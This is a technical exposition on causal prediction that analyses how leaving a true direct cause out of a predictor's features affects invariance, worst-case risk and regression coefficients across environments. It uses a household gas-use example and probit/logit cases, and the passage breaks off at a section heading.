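# Leaving a True Cause Out of a Causal Predictor's Feature Set

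## Causal parents, invariance and how a parent gets left out

A causal predictor forecasts an outcome using only its direct causes, ignoring even features that closely track the outcome in the training data. This is appealing because people often train a model on one population and use it on another. A correlation that held in one hospital, country or decade may not hold in the next, but the process that produces the outcome is more likely to have stayed the same. However, this argument assumes that the feature set includes every direct cause, and in practice some tend to be missing.

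### Parents, environments and risk

The formal setting is the structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of some other variables and a noise term of its own. Take houses and the gas they burn over a winter. Let $X$ be how cold the winter was, $Z$ how draughty the house is, $Y$ the gas burned and $B$ the gas bill:

$$X \leftarrow N_X, \qquad Z \leftarrow \delta X + N_Z, \qquad Y \leftarrow \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon, \qquad B \leftarrow pY + N_B$$

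The arrows mean that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the other way round. The variables in $Y$'s equation, $X$ and $Z$, are its parents, or direct causes. The bill is a child of $Y$: it correlates very strongly with gas use and causes none of it. Each equation, together with the distribution of its noise, is the mechanism of the variable on its left. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the equations contain no loops. (The coefficient $\delta$ is there because builders in cold places seal houses better, which would make it negative.)

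An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If the supplier doubles the tariff $p$, bills change in this model but gas use does not, although real households would turn the heating down. If a city pays to seal every window, $Z$ gets a new equation, and the change affects $Y$ and $B$ but not the weather.

An environment is one population, place or period with its own distribution of all these variables. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive time. He distinguishes the environments in the data from a much larger set that someone may face later, such as all other countries or all future periods. Here a "source" is an environment that supplied training data, and a "target" is one where the predictor is used.

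The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected squared error there, $R_e(f) = E_e[(Y - f)^2]$. Its worst-case risk is the largest $R_e(f)$ over a stated set of environments. The set must be stated because a predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk over a wide set of environments and still have higher risk than another predictor in every environment of a narrower set.

### Why the complete parent set gives a stable relation

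With the winter and the draughtiness of the house fixed, $Y$ can vary only through $\varepsilon$. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ are part of $Y$'s mechanism, so a new climate, a different stock of houses or a new tariff does not change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ and $Z$. This property is called invariance, meaning that the distribution of $Y$ given a set of features is the same in every environment under consideration. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

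The argument requires that the environment does not act on $Y$ directly and does not alter the mechanism that links the parents to $Y$. A town that installs more efficient boilers violates the second condition, because the same cold and draughts then lead to less gas use.

Features outside the parent set do not have this protection. A regression of gas use on the bill predicts well while the tariff holds, because its slope is close to $1/p$. If the tariff doubles, the same regression predicts twice the gas actually burned. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that invariance may also fail when the analyst drops a direct cause or replaces one with an indirect cause. In the gas example, if builders in one of two regions are careless, houses in the two regions burn different amounts in equally cold winters. The distribution of $Y$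 given $X$ alone then differs between environments, although nothing about heating has changed. A change in the distribution of $Y$ given the included features is a Y|X shift (other authors call it "concept shift").

The full set of parents is invariant, but other sets may be too. For example, every set of features is invariant if all the environments are identical.

### The worst-case guarantee

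The main theoretical case for causal predictors is a minimax theorem by Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Suppose the conditional distribution of $Y$ given some set of the available features, such as the complete set of parents, is invariant. Across all distributions that share this conditional distribution but may differ in any way in their features, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the conditional mean of $Y$ given that set, even if it uses every available feature.

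To prove this, we take any rival predictor and any distribution $Q$ in the class, and build a new distribution that keeps the joint distribution of $Y$ and its parents from $Q$ but draws all the other features independently of them. The new distribution is also in the class, since $Y$ given its parents has not changed. Under it, the other features carry no information about $Y$, so the rival can at best match the conditional mean given the parents. The causal predictor has the same risk as under $Q$, because it uses only the parents. So for every environment there is another where the rival does at least as badly as the causal predictor did in the original.

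The theorem depends on the following:

- The feature set contains an invariant subset across the source environments. The parents qualify if they are all there and no environment intervenes on $Y$.
- The invariance extends to the target. Training data cannot test this, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any nontrivial guarantee about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this type.
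- The class of shifts is as rich as the invariance allows. It has to include the case from the proof, where every other feature loses its connection to the outcome.
- Error means squared error. The simplest version also requires $Y$ to be linear in the invariant features with independent noise. A more general version drops linearity and compares continuous functions.
- The predictor is the true conditional mean, so the error from estimating it on a finite sample comes on top.

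The case for the causal predictor depends most on the richness assumption. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, note that when shifts have bounded strength, other predictors can be more accurate than the causal one. If tariffs never change by more than a few per cent, for example, it would be foolish to drop the bill as a feature. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared average target risk, in a model where one extra feature is an effect of $Y$ and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. When the mean strength is zero, least squares on all features, fitted to the pooled source data, has an average target risk at least as high as the causal predictor's. When the mean is not zero, the causal predictor is guaranteed to have the lower average risk only if the strengths vary enough.

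The theorem requires only that the set of features be invariant, so they need not be causes of $Y$. If we drop $Z$ from the gas example, the theorem still covers the predictor based on $X$ alone, but only over environments where the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to regions with careless builders.

### Three ways to lose a parent

A causal parent is often left out because nobody measured it. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) modelled the fertility rates of countries from nine features, including infant mortality, GDP per capita and the share of people in cities, with continents as the environments. One theory attributes fertility decline in large part to the spread of new ideas about family size. None of the nine features measures this, and they concede that such variables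 are harder to measure. Zuo and Wang treat this as the normal case and split the parents into observed and unobserved ones. The distribution of $Y$ given the observed parents is then an average over the unobserved ones, with weights that can differ between environments.

An expert may also leave out a parent that is in the dataset because they doubt it is a cause. For example, the thermostat setting drives gas use, but households also turn it down after an expensive month, so in yearly data it is partly an effect. An analyst who wants a list free of effects removes it. This is reasonable if wrongly including a feature is the only error that matters, but it leaves out a real parent whenever the doubt was misplaced.

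The remaining route is a discovery algorithm, and here the omissions follow from the design. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced, works in two steps. For every subset of the features, it tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same across the source environments. Then it returns the intersection of all the subsets that the test did not reject, that is, the features that appear in every one of them. Peters and colleagues proved that, if each test has a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$,

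$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq \text{parents of } Y) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the returned set. The true parent set passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. This bounds the chance of including a false parent. It puts no limit on how many true ones go missing, and the empty set satisfies it perfectly.

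Suppose features 1 and 2 are the parents of $Y$, and feature 3 is nearly a copy of feature 2. The set {1,2} passes the test because it is the parent set, and {1,3} passes because features 2 and 3 are too similar to distinguish in the data. If those are the only accepted sets, the method returns their intersection, {1}, and leaves out feature 2 even though every test worked correctly. Heinze-Deml and colleagues observe that the accepted sets hold more information than their intersection. Here they show that one of features 2 and 3 must be a parent, though not which one. On their fertility data, the intersection was empty. Two of the nine features were infant mortality and under-five mortality, which overlap by definition, and such pairs can empty the intersection.

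More data will not always help. Peters and colleagues give an example with two parents, $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$, where $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$ and the noise in $X_2$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon_3$. One environment is undisturbed, one sets $X_2$ to zero and one sets $X_3$ to zero. In the first two, $Y$ is $\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$, because $X_2$ either cancels or is zero. In the third, $Y$ is $X_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the method returns neither parent, even with unlimited data. Peters and colleagues note that this cancellation is a special case, but their sufficient conditions for finding every parent are still demanding. One version requires a separate intervention on every variable except $Y$. For some graph structures, a single intervention is enough if it is on the parent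 that all the other parents feed into.

In applications, invariant causal prediction returns few features. Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, report a simulated dataset, which they call relatively extreme, with ten candidate features, eight of them true causes. At a nominal error level of 0.2, the method returned one of the eight. Peters and colleagues applied it to 4,739 American school pupils to find what determines whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. The test accepted 1,565 of 8,192 possible feature sets, and the only significant features were the pupil's test score and the father's lack of a college degree. Nobody knows the true parent set, but family income, which was among the recorded attributes, is hard to rule out.

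Practical shortcuts also leave out parents. On a yeast dataset of 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first used a regression method to cut the candidates to ten for each target gene, and then tested only sets of up to three. A parent dropped in the screening cannot be recovered later, and a gene with four parents never has its full set tested. The analysis found eight significant effects in the whole genome, six of which agreed with gene-deletion experiments held back for checking. This precision is good, but the eight effects are surely a small fraction of the real network.

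These omissions are acceptable in causal discovery, where a false claim is worse than a missed one, but the trade-off is different for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that with identical environments, invariant causal prediction selects no features and can only predict the mean, even though every feature is then safe to use. Their own procedure picks the accepted set with the lowest validation error, so it may include features that are not causes.

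### The running model

However the parent went missing, the smallest model with the problem in it is the gas equation without the bill:

$$Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2$$

$X$ stands for the included features (just one, for simplicity) and $Z$ for the omitted parent, so $\gamma$ is not zero. All variables have mean zero unless an environment shifts them. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$ and $Z$, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same in every environment. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$ may differ between environments in their means, their variances and the dependence slope $\delta$, which is the slope of $Z$ on $X$ within an environment. When $X$ and $Z$ both have variance one, $\delta$ equals their correlation $\rho$.

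A predictor with both parents and the right coefficients has risk $\sigma^2$ in every environment, however the distribution of $X$ and $Z$ changes. A predictor with only $X$ has to estimate the term $\gamma Z$ from $X$, and how well it can do so depends first on whether $X$ carries any information about $Z$.

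## Leaving out a parent that is independent of the included features

Suppose that houses in cold places are exactly as draughty as houses in mild ones, so that $X$ carries no information about $Z$ and the dependence slope $\delta$ is zero. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) gives the usual view that, in linear regression, leaving out $Z$ keeps the remaining coefficients consistent and unbiased and only increases the residual variance. This is correct within one environment, but a predictor that has to work in another environment also needs $Z$ to have the same distribution there. With a binary outcome, leaving out $Z$ changes the coefficients even if no distribution changes.

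### Averaging over the missing parent

In environment $e$, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is an average over the values that $Z$ can take:

$$P_e(Y \mid X) = \int P_e(Y \mid X, Z)\, P_e(Z \mid X)\, dZ = \int P(Y \mid X, Z)\, P_e(Z \mid X)\, dZ$$

The first equality is the law of total probability. The second drops the subscript from one factor because $X$ and $Z$ together are all the parents of $Y$ and the distribution of $Y$ given both is invariant. The environment enters only through the weights $P_e(Z \mid X)$. In the gas example, these are the shares of houses at each level of draughtiness among those that had a given winter.

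This gives a sufficient condition for invariance: if $P_e(Z \mid X)$ is the same in every environment, so is $P_e(Y \mid X)$. The distribution of $X$ does not appear in the formula. We can therefore take a predictor from a mild region to a cold one without any Y|X shift, provided that houses facing a given winter are as draughty as before. (It may still have to extrapolate to winters it never saw in training, which is a separate problem.)

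*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) derives the same condition for medical risk models, starting from a failure of invariance. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation has a short version that uses age, sex and an estimate of kidney function, and a longer version that adds a urine test. Doctors often order the urine test only when something worries them, so the patients who have a result are a selected group, in effect a second environment. Delord proves that if the longer model is invariant between the selected group and all patients, and the short one is not, then the distribution of the missing predictor given the included ones must differ between the groups, and the missing predictor must carry information about the outcome that the included ones lack. Selection that depends only on the included predictors, however strong, therefore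 leaves the short model invariant if the longer one is. None of these predictors has to cause kidney failure, since the argument only uses the invariance of the outcome given $X$ and $Z$.

$P(Y \mid X)$ can stay the same even when the distribution of $Z$ changes. For example, if $Y$ depends on $Z$ only through $Z^2$, replacing $Z$ with $-Z$ can change the distribution of $Z$ but leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. Delord calls exact cancellation possible but non-generic, meaning it would take a coincidence.

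When $Z$ is independent of $X$ in every environment, $P_e(Z \mid X) = P_e(Z)$, so the condition requires only that the missing parent $Z$ have the same distribution in every environment.

### The additive case

In the running model, set $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and give $X$, $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ variance one. Then

$$Y = X + (Z + \varepsilon)$$

and the bracket is independent of $X$, with mean zero and variance 2. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X) = \beta + \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and the last term is zero, so the slope is still the causal coefficient. The outcome has variance 3. A predictor with both parents explains two thirds of this and has risk 1, and a predictor with $X$ alone explains one third and has risk 2. In general, the omission raises the risk from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2 \mathrm{Var}(Z)$.

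Leaving out the parent also increases the amount of training data needed. When $\mathrm{Var}(X)=1$, the sampling variance of the estimated slope is roughly the residual variance divided by the sample size, so here it takes twice as many houses to estimate the slope as precisely as before.

The risk stays at 2 however the distribution of $X$ shifts. If winters in the new region are colder, or vary three times as much, the predictor's error is still $Z + \varepsilon$. No other function of $X$ does better in any of these environments, so the lowest achievable worst-case risk over shifts in $X$ alone is 2, and leaving out $Z$ only adds noise.

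### What happens when the missing parent shifts

Now take the same predictor, $f(X) = X$, to a target where $Z$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$ and is still independent of $X$. The error is again $Z + \varepsilon$, but the risk is

$$R = 1 + v + m^2$$

If the variance of $Z$ becomes 4, the risk is 5. If its mean moves by 2 and its variance stays at 1, the risk is 6. In both cases $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same as in training, and $X$ and $Z$ remain uncorrelated.

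I consider the predictor's wrong stated uncertainty a worse failure than its higher risk. A town with both leaky farmhouses and sealed new flats has a wider spread of $Z$, but $f(X) = X$ is still the best function of $X$ there, and 5 is the lowest risk possible without knowing about the draughts. The prediction intervals, however, are too narrow. If all the variables are normally distributed, 95% intervals from the source cover only about 78% of the houses in the target.

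The shift in the mean is different because much of the loss is avoidable. Here $E[Y \mid X] = X + 2$, so forecasts are too low by 2 on average. A predictor with the right intercept would have risk 2 instead of 6. The 95% intervals from the source cover $Y$ about 71% of the time.

Zuo and Wang analyze the same situation, with one observed and one unobserved parent that are independent of each other. When the mean of the unobserved parent moves between environments, no subset of the observed features is invariant. A method that requires invariance therefore selects no features and predicts the pooled mean, which in their example has higher risk in every environment than the predictor based on the observed parent. The observed parent also lowers risk in the example above, despite failing the invariance test. In the target where the mean of $Z$ moved by 2, $f(X) = X$ has risk 6, while always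 predicting the source mean has risk 7.

If the mean of $Z$ can shift by any amount, the worst-case risk is infinite, even though $Z$ is uncorrelated with every feature in every environment. So the claim that omitting an independent parent "only inflates noise" holds only if that parent's distribution is stable, which is hard to check for an unmeasured variable.

### Independent of all the features at once

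With several features, $Z$ has to be independent of all of them jointly, not just of each one separately. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips with values $\pm 1$, and let $Z = X_1 X_2$. Knowing either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone does not help to guess $Z$, but knowing both gives $Z$ exactly.

Let $Y = X_1 + X_2 + Z + \varepsilon$, with noise variance one and $Z = X_1 X_2$ in the source, and leave out $Z$. A linear regression finds the right slopes and has risk 2. A flexible learner, such as a boosted tree model, can learn the product $X_1 X_2$ and reach risk 1, the same as if $Z$ were included. If a separate coin flip decides $Z$ in the target, the linear predictor still has risk 2, but the flexible one has risk 3 because its product term no longer tracks $Z$. In a target where $Z = -X_1 X_2$, the flexible predictor's risk is 5.

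$Z$ has mean zero, variance one and zero correlation with each feature, so a table of pairwise correlations would look the same in all three environments. But the distribution of $Y$ given $(X_1, X_2)$ changes, because the weights in the averaging formula depend on both features together.

Joint independence can also fail when someone adds a feature that $X$ and $Z$ both influence, because $X$ and $Z$ become related among cases that share a value of that feature.

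### Interactions

So far, a degree of cold has added the same amount of gas use in every house. In reality, cold should matter more in a draughty house, which calls for an interaction term:

$$Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \kappa X Z + \varepsilon$$

With $Z$ independent of $X$, averaging over $Z$ gives

$$E_e[Y \mid X] = \gamma E_e[Z] + (\beta + \kappa E_e[Z])\,X, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_e(Y \mid X) = \sigma^2 + (\gamma + \kappa X)^2\, \mathrm{Var}_e(Z)$$

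The slope is now the average effect of $X$ over the houses in the environment. If the distribution of $Z$ is the same in every environment, so is this average, and invariance holds, although the slope equals $\beta$ only when $Z$ has mean zero. If the mean of $Z$ changes, the slope changes too, so the error is no longer constant and correcting the intercept would not remove it.

For example, suppose all the coefficients are one, $X$ and $Z$ have mean zero and variance one in the source, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The best predictor in the source is then $f(X) = X$, with risk 3. If the mean of $Z$ is 2 in the target, the best predictor there is $2 + 3X$, and the risk of $f$ is 11, compared with 6 for the same shift in the additive model. Refitting in the target would bring the risk back to 3.

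The noise also depends on $X$. In this example the contribution of $Z$ is zero at $X = -1$ and grows with distance from that point. If the distribution of $Z$ stays the same and only the variance of $X$ rises from 1 to 4, the risk doubles from 3 to 6 although $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. A jump in error therefore does not prove a Y|X shift. For the same reason, a test that compares the distribution of residuals between environments, as some versions of invariant causal prediction do, could reject $X$ even when its relation to $Y$ is invariant.

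Randomising $X$ would not help either. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, consider a parent $Z$ of $Y$ that also influences $X$, and let the distribution of $Z$ drift. The effect of $X$ at each fixed value of $Z$ stays the same, but the average effect changes because it weights those effects by the distribution of $Z$. A randomised trial removes any dependence between $X$ and $Z$, but it estimates this average effect, so its result applies only to populations with a similar mix of $Z$.

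### Binary outcomes

Suppose that instead of gas use we only see whether a household exceeded the allowance in its contract. Then $Y = 1$ if $\beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon$ is above a threshold, which we can set to zero, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. If $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, this is the probit model,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, Z) = \Phi(\beta X + \gamma Z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If $\varepsilon$ has a standard logistic distribution instead, with variance $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$, we get logistic regression, where the log-odds of $Y = 1$ are linear in $X$ and $Z$.

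Now leave out $Z$, and assume that it is normal and independent of $X$. The unseen part $\gamma Z + \varepsilon$ is normal with mean $\gamma E_e[Z]$ and variance $1 + \gamma^2 \mathrm{Var}_e(Z)$, so

$$P_e(Y = 1 \mid X) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X + \gamma E_e[Z]}{\sqrt{1 + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}_e(Z)}}\right)$$

The model without $Z$ is still a probit model, but its slope is $\beta / \sqrt{1 + \gamma^2 \mathrm{Var}_e(Z)}$. When $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\mathrm{Var}_e(Z)$ all equal 1, the slope falls from 1 to 0.71, even though $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, gives this formula and cites Finney (1971) for the proof.

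Omitting an independent parent doesn't shrink the coefficients of a linear model, because $Y$ has units and the extra noise is included in the residual variance. A yes-or-no outcome has no units. Doubling $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the noise together would produce exactly the same data, so a probit or logistic regression fixes the size of the noise by convention and expresses the coefficients relative to it. When the omitted parent's effect becomes part of the noise, the coefficients must shrink.

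Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, illustrates this with artificial data on whether pupils go to university. IQ and sex both matter and are uncorrelated, and girls are more likely to go. The coefficient of IQ is 0.80 in a logistic regression without sex and 0.99 with it. We can nearly reproduce this by hand. Suppose the slope of IQ is 1, and the log-odds at average IQ are $+1$ for girls and $-1$ for boys. The probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.5, or log-odds of 0. One unit higher on the IQ scale, the log-odds are 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.5, which average 0.69, or log-odds of 0.80. The log-odds rose by 1 in each group, but the log-odds of the average probability rose by only 0.80, because averaging two S-shaped curves that are shifted horizontally from each other gives a flatter curve.

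The next unit of IQ raises the averaged log-odds by 0.87 and the one after by 0.94, so the averaged curve is not exactly logistic. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, note that many common regression models that are right with all the covariates are generally wrong after dropping one that is associated with the outcome. (The probit model with a normal $Z$ is an exception.) A logistic regression on IQ alone fits a single slope, which depends on which IQ values are common in the training data. In a population with much higher IQs, the fitted curve would be somewhat off even though the true $P(Y \mid X)$ was the same.

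For logistic regression, an approximate version of the probit formula replaces the 1 under the root with 3.29 and multiplies by $\sqrt{3.29}$. This approximation slightly understates the flattening in simulations. Mood simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each, with a true slope of 1 and independent standard normal $X$ and $Z$. When $\gamma$ was 0.5, 1 and 2, the average slope without $Z$ was 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61, compared with 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67 from the formula. Cramer found a similar gap and attributes it to the changed shape of the noise. In his simulations, where $X$, $Z$ and the noise contribute equally and the formula gives 0.70, the slope fell to 0.66 for a normal $Z$ and to 0.61 for a $Z$ with only two values.

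Neuhaus and Jewell (1991) show in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* that in other models the direction of the bias depends on the geometry of the link function, which connects the linear formula to the mean of the outcome. With a logarithmic link, often used for counts, $E[Y \mid X, Z] = e^{\beta X + \gamma Z}$, and averaging over an independent $Z$ gives $e^{\beta X} E[e^{\gamma Z}]$. The slope is unchanged, but the level now depends on the spread of $Z$. If $\gamma = 1$ and $Z$ is normal with mean zero, raising its variance from 1 to 4 multiplies the expected counts by about 4.5.

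### Is the flatter curve wrong?

A measure of association is collapsible if leaving out an independent variable does not change it. More precisely, *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) requires the measure computed without that variable to equal the average of the measures computed at each of its values. Differences in means are collapsible and odds ratios are not. An older use of "confounding" included the change in a non-collapsible measure when an independent variable is left out, according to *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), although nothing confounds the effect of $X$ when $X$ and $Z$ are separate causes of $Y$. If a coefficient grows after a control is added, that does not prove the control was a confounder. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) gives this warning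 about its own results on smoking and alcohol use, where the estimates that account for unobserved differences between people are larger.

Whether the flattening counts as bias depends on the question. Mood says that neither kind of curve is inherently wrong. The flatter one describes how the share of university entrants changes with IQ in the whole population, while the steeper ones come closer to what a change in IQ would do for an individual. Mood's article is best known for warning against interpreting and comparing odds ratios. Buis (2015) replied in a talk, *Logistic regression*, that the usual interpretations are often fine.

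The flatter curve is correct for a predictor that only has $X$, because it is the true $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$. By the averaging formula, it is invariant as long as the distribution of $Z$ is. An analyst who plugs in the causal coefficient from a better-measured study will make the forecasts worse. In the probit example with everything equal to one, the true probability at $X = 2$ is 92%, but the causal coefficient gives 98%. In the linear additive model, however, the causal coefficient is also the best weight for prediction.

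Omitting $Z$ barely changes effects on the probability scale. Mood compared average marginal effects, which are the slopes of the probability curve averaged over all individuals. Adding $Z$ to the model changed the average marginal effect only from 0.143 to 0.142, but raised the log-odds coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01. In Cramer's simulations, the corresponding average was 0.129 both with and without the omitted variable. Cramer credits Wooldridge (2002) with the proof for the probit model. Earlier, Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi (1984) studied randomised experiments and, in Cramer's summary, traced the inconsistency to the changed distribution of the noise.

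The omission still reduces accuracy. With error again measured as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the risk in the probit example is 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%, 0.196 for the predictor with $X$ alone, and 0.134 for the predictor with both parents. Leaving out the second parent therefore loses a little over half of the improvement over the constant forecast.

### When the spread of the missing parent differs

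In the additive model, a larger variance of $Z$ increased the best predictor's errors but did not change the predictor itself. With a binary outcome it changes the predictor too, because $\mathrm{Var}_e(Z)$ is in the denominator of the slope. If the variance of $Z$ goes from 1 to 4 in the probit example, while its mean and all causal coefficients stay the same, the slope falls from 0.71 to 0.45. At $X = 2$, a predictor fitted in the source forecasts 92%, while the true probability in the target is 81%.

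The wrong slope does less damage than this suggests. The risk of the source predictor in the target is 0.228, and the best possible predictor based on $X$ has 0.223, so nearly all of the increase from 0.196 is unavoidable. With several included features, all their coefficients shrink by the same factor, so, as Mood points out, their relative sizes within a model don't change. A predictor that only ranks people by risk would therefore still rank them as well as the included features allow. The wrong slope is a problem for uses that need the probability itself, such as treating everyone above 90%.

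Allison's paper gives an example using data on promotion to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female American biochemists who received their doctorates in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In separate logistic regressions, every coefficient was smaller for women than for men. Each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. Allison argues that this may not mean women got less credit for their publications. He suggests that women's careers in that period were probably more varied, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more for their promotions, which would shrink all of the women's coefficients.

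Allison then fitted a model in which the underlying coefficients are the same for men and women and only the spread of the unmeasured factors differs. The estimated standard deviation was 26% lower for men. Allowing the coefficients to differ as well did not fit significantly better ($p = 0.13$), and the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant. He warns against drawing substantive conclusions from these regressions because they use a much reduced set of variables. Even so, they show that the relation between $Y$ and $X$ can differ between two groups while a single mechanism fits both.

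A smaller $\beta$ and a larger $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ both flatten the curve, and with one feature the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the data without an extra assumption. Allison's method assumes that at least one coefficient is the same in both groups. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that this method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. Mood explains one of these problems, drawing on earlier work by Williams. If several effects really are weaker in one group, the method can wrongly attribute this to residual variation. For a forecaster, either explanation means a Y|X shift, but measuring $Z$ would restore a common relation only if the spread of $Z$ is responsible, not if the coefficients differ.

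The same thing can happen over time within one study. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) covers studies that analyse observational records as if they came from a series of randomised trials, and often pool the results across starting dates. Selective dropout changes the mix of patients who remain, so the coefficient of a logistic regression that omits their other characteristics drifts even though the causal effect is constant. The problem may be widespread, since a review the paper cites found that 30 of 38 such studies reported odds ratios or hazard ratios.

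Hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups experience an event among those who have not yet had it, are not collapsible either, and the omitted parent does not stay independent of the included feature. Suppose a treatment protects against death and doctors assign it at random, so it starts out independent of an unmeasured frailty. Frail patients die sooner, and more of them die in the untreated group. A year later, the surviving treated patients are frailer on average than the surviving untreated ones, so treatment is now correlated with frailty. A model of survival beyond the first year that is fitted to these patients without frailty therefore omits a parent correlated with the included feature.

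## Leaving out a parent that is correlated with the included features

A missing parent $Z$ is rarely independent of the remaining features $X$. Cold places have tighter houses, sicker patients get more treatment, and among the survivors of a randomised study, treatment becomes correlated with frailty. When $X$ helps predict $Z$, a regression on $X$ alone attributes some of $Z$'s effect to $X$. The amount depends on the environment, so leaving out $Z$ can make the regression differ between environments as well as add noise.

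### The slope formula

Within environment $e$, split $Z$ into the part that a straight line in $X$ predicts and a remainder $R$ that is uncorrelated with $X$:

$$Z = a_e + \delta_e X + R$$

Substituting this into $Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon$ gives

$$Y = \gamma a_e + (\beta + \gamma\delta_e)\,X + (\gamma R + \varepsilon)$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with $X$, so a regression of $Y$ on $X$ in this environment has slope

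$$\theta_e = \beta + \gamma\delta_e$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of $X$ on $Y$ when $Z$ is held fixed, $\gamma$ is the effect of the missing parent $Z$, and $\delta_e$ is how much higher $Z$ tends to be when $X$ is one unit higher. The product $\gamma\delta_e$ is the amount that leaving out $Z$ adds to the coefficient on $X$. Only $\delta_e$ has a subscript, because it describes how $X$ and $Z$ are associated in environment $e$.

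In the gas example, let $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\delta = -0.3$. The regression slope is 0.7, which understates how much gas use rises with each degree of cold. In a region where builders ignore the climate, the slope is 1, so a model fitted in the first region forecasts too little gas use there in the coldest winters.

Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), David Cox named it after Cochran, who published it in 1938, and a special case appeared in Fisher's work in 1925. $\theta_e$ is biased as an estimate of $\beta$, but it is the best slope for predicting from $X$ alone in environment $e$.

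If $X$ is a yes-or-no feature, $\delta_e$ is the difference in the mean of $Z$ between the two groups. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the version with other features in the regression, where the relevant difference is what remains after adjusting for them.

With several included features, $\delta_e$ is the vector of coefficients from a regression of $Z$ on all of them together. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) writes out the algebra for one feature at a time. Let $\tilde X$ be what is left of $X$ after regressing it on the other included features. Then the credit is

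$$\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, \tilde X)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde X)}$$

The omission can therefore distort the coefficient of a feature that is uncorrelated with $Z$. For example, suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Z$ all have variance one, $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.5 with both $X_2$ and $Z$, and $X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Z$. Leaving out $Z$ then makes the coefficient of $X_1$ too high by $0.67\gamma$ and that of $X_2$ too low by $0.33\gamma$. The regression uses $X_2$ to subtract the part of $X_1$ that is uncorrelated with $Z$.

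### Correlation alone does not break invariance

The coefficient $\theta_e$ can differ from the causal coefficient $\beta$ and still be the same in every environment. By the averaging formula of the previous section, $P_e(Y \mid X)$ depends on the environment only through $P_e(Z \mid X)$. If all variables are normal, that distribution is determined by the intercept $a_e$, the slope $\delta_e$ and the variance of $R$. If all three are the same in every environment, so is $P(Y \mid X)$, and the predictor works in all of them, even when $X$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.9.

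The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is also a poor guide to whether $\delta$ has changed. Let $Z = 0.5X + R$ with $\mathrm{Var}(R) = 0.5$. If the variance of $X$ rises from 2 to 8, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.89, but $\delta$ is still 0.5 and the slope of $Y$ on $X$ doesn't change. If instead every value of $Z$ doubles and $X$ stays the same, the correlation doesn't change but $\delta$ doubles.

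Peters and colleagues note that with normally distributed data, any set of features passes the invariance test in a single environment. The slope $\theta_e$ therefore looks exactly like a causal coefficient until a second environment has a different slope. Which shifts change the slope depends on why $X$ and $Z$ are correlated, and there are four common reasons for the correlation.

### The missing parent causes an included feature

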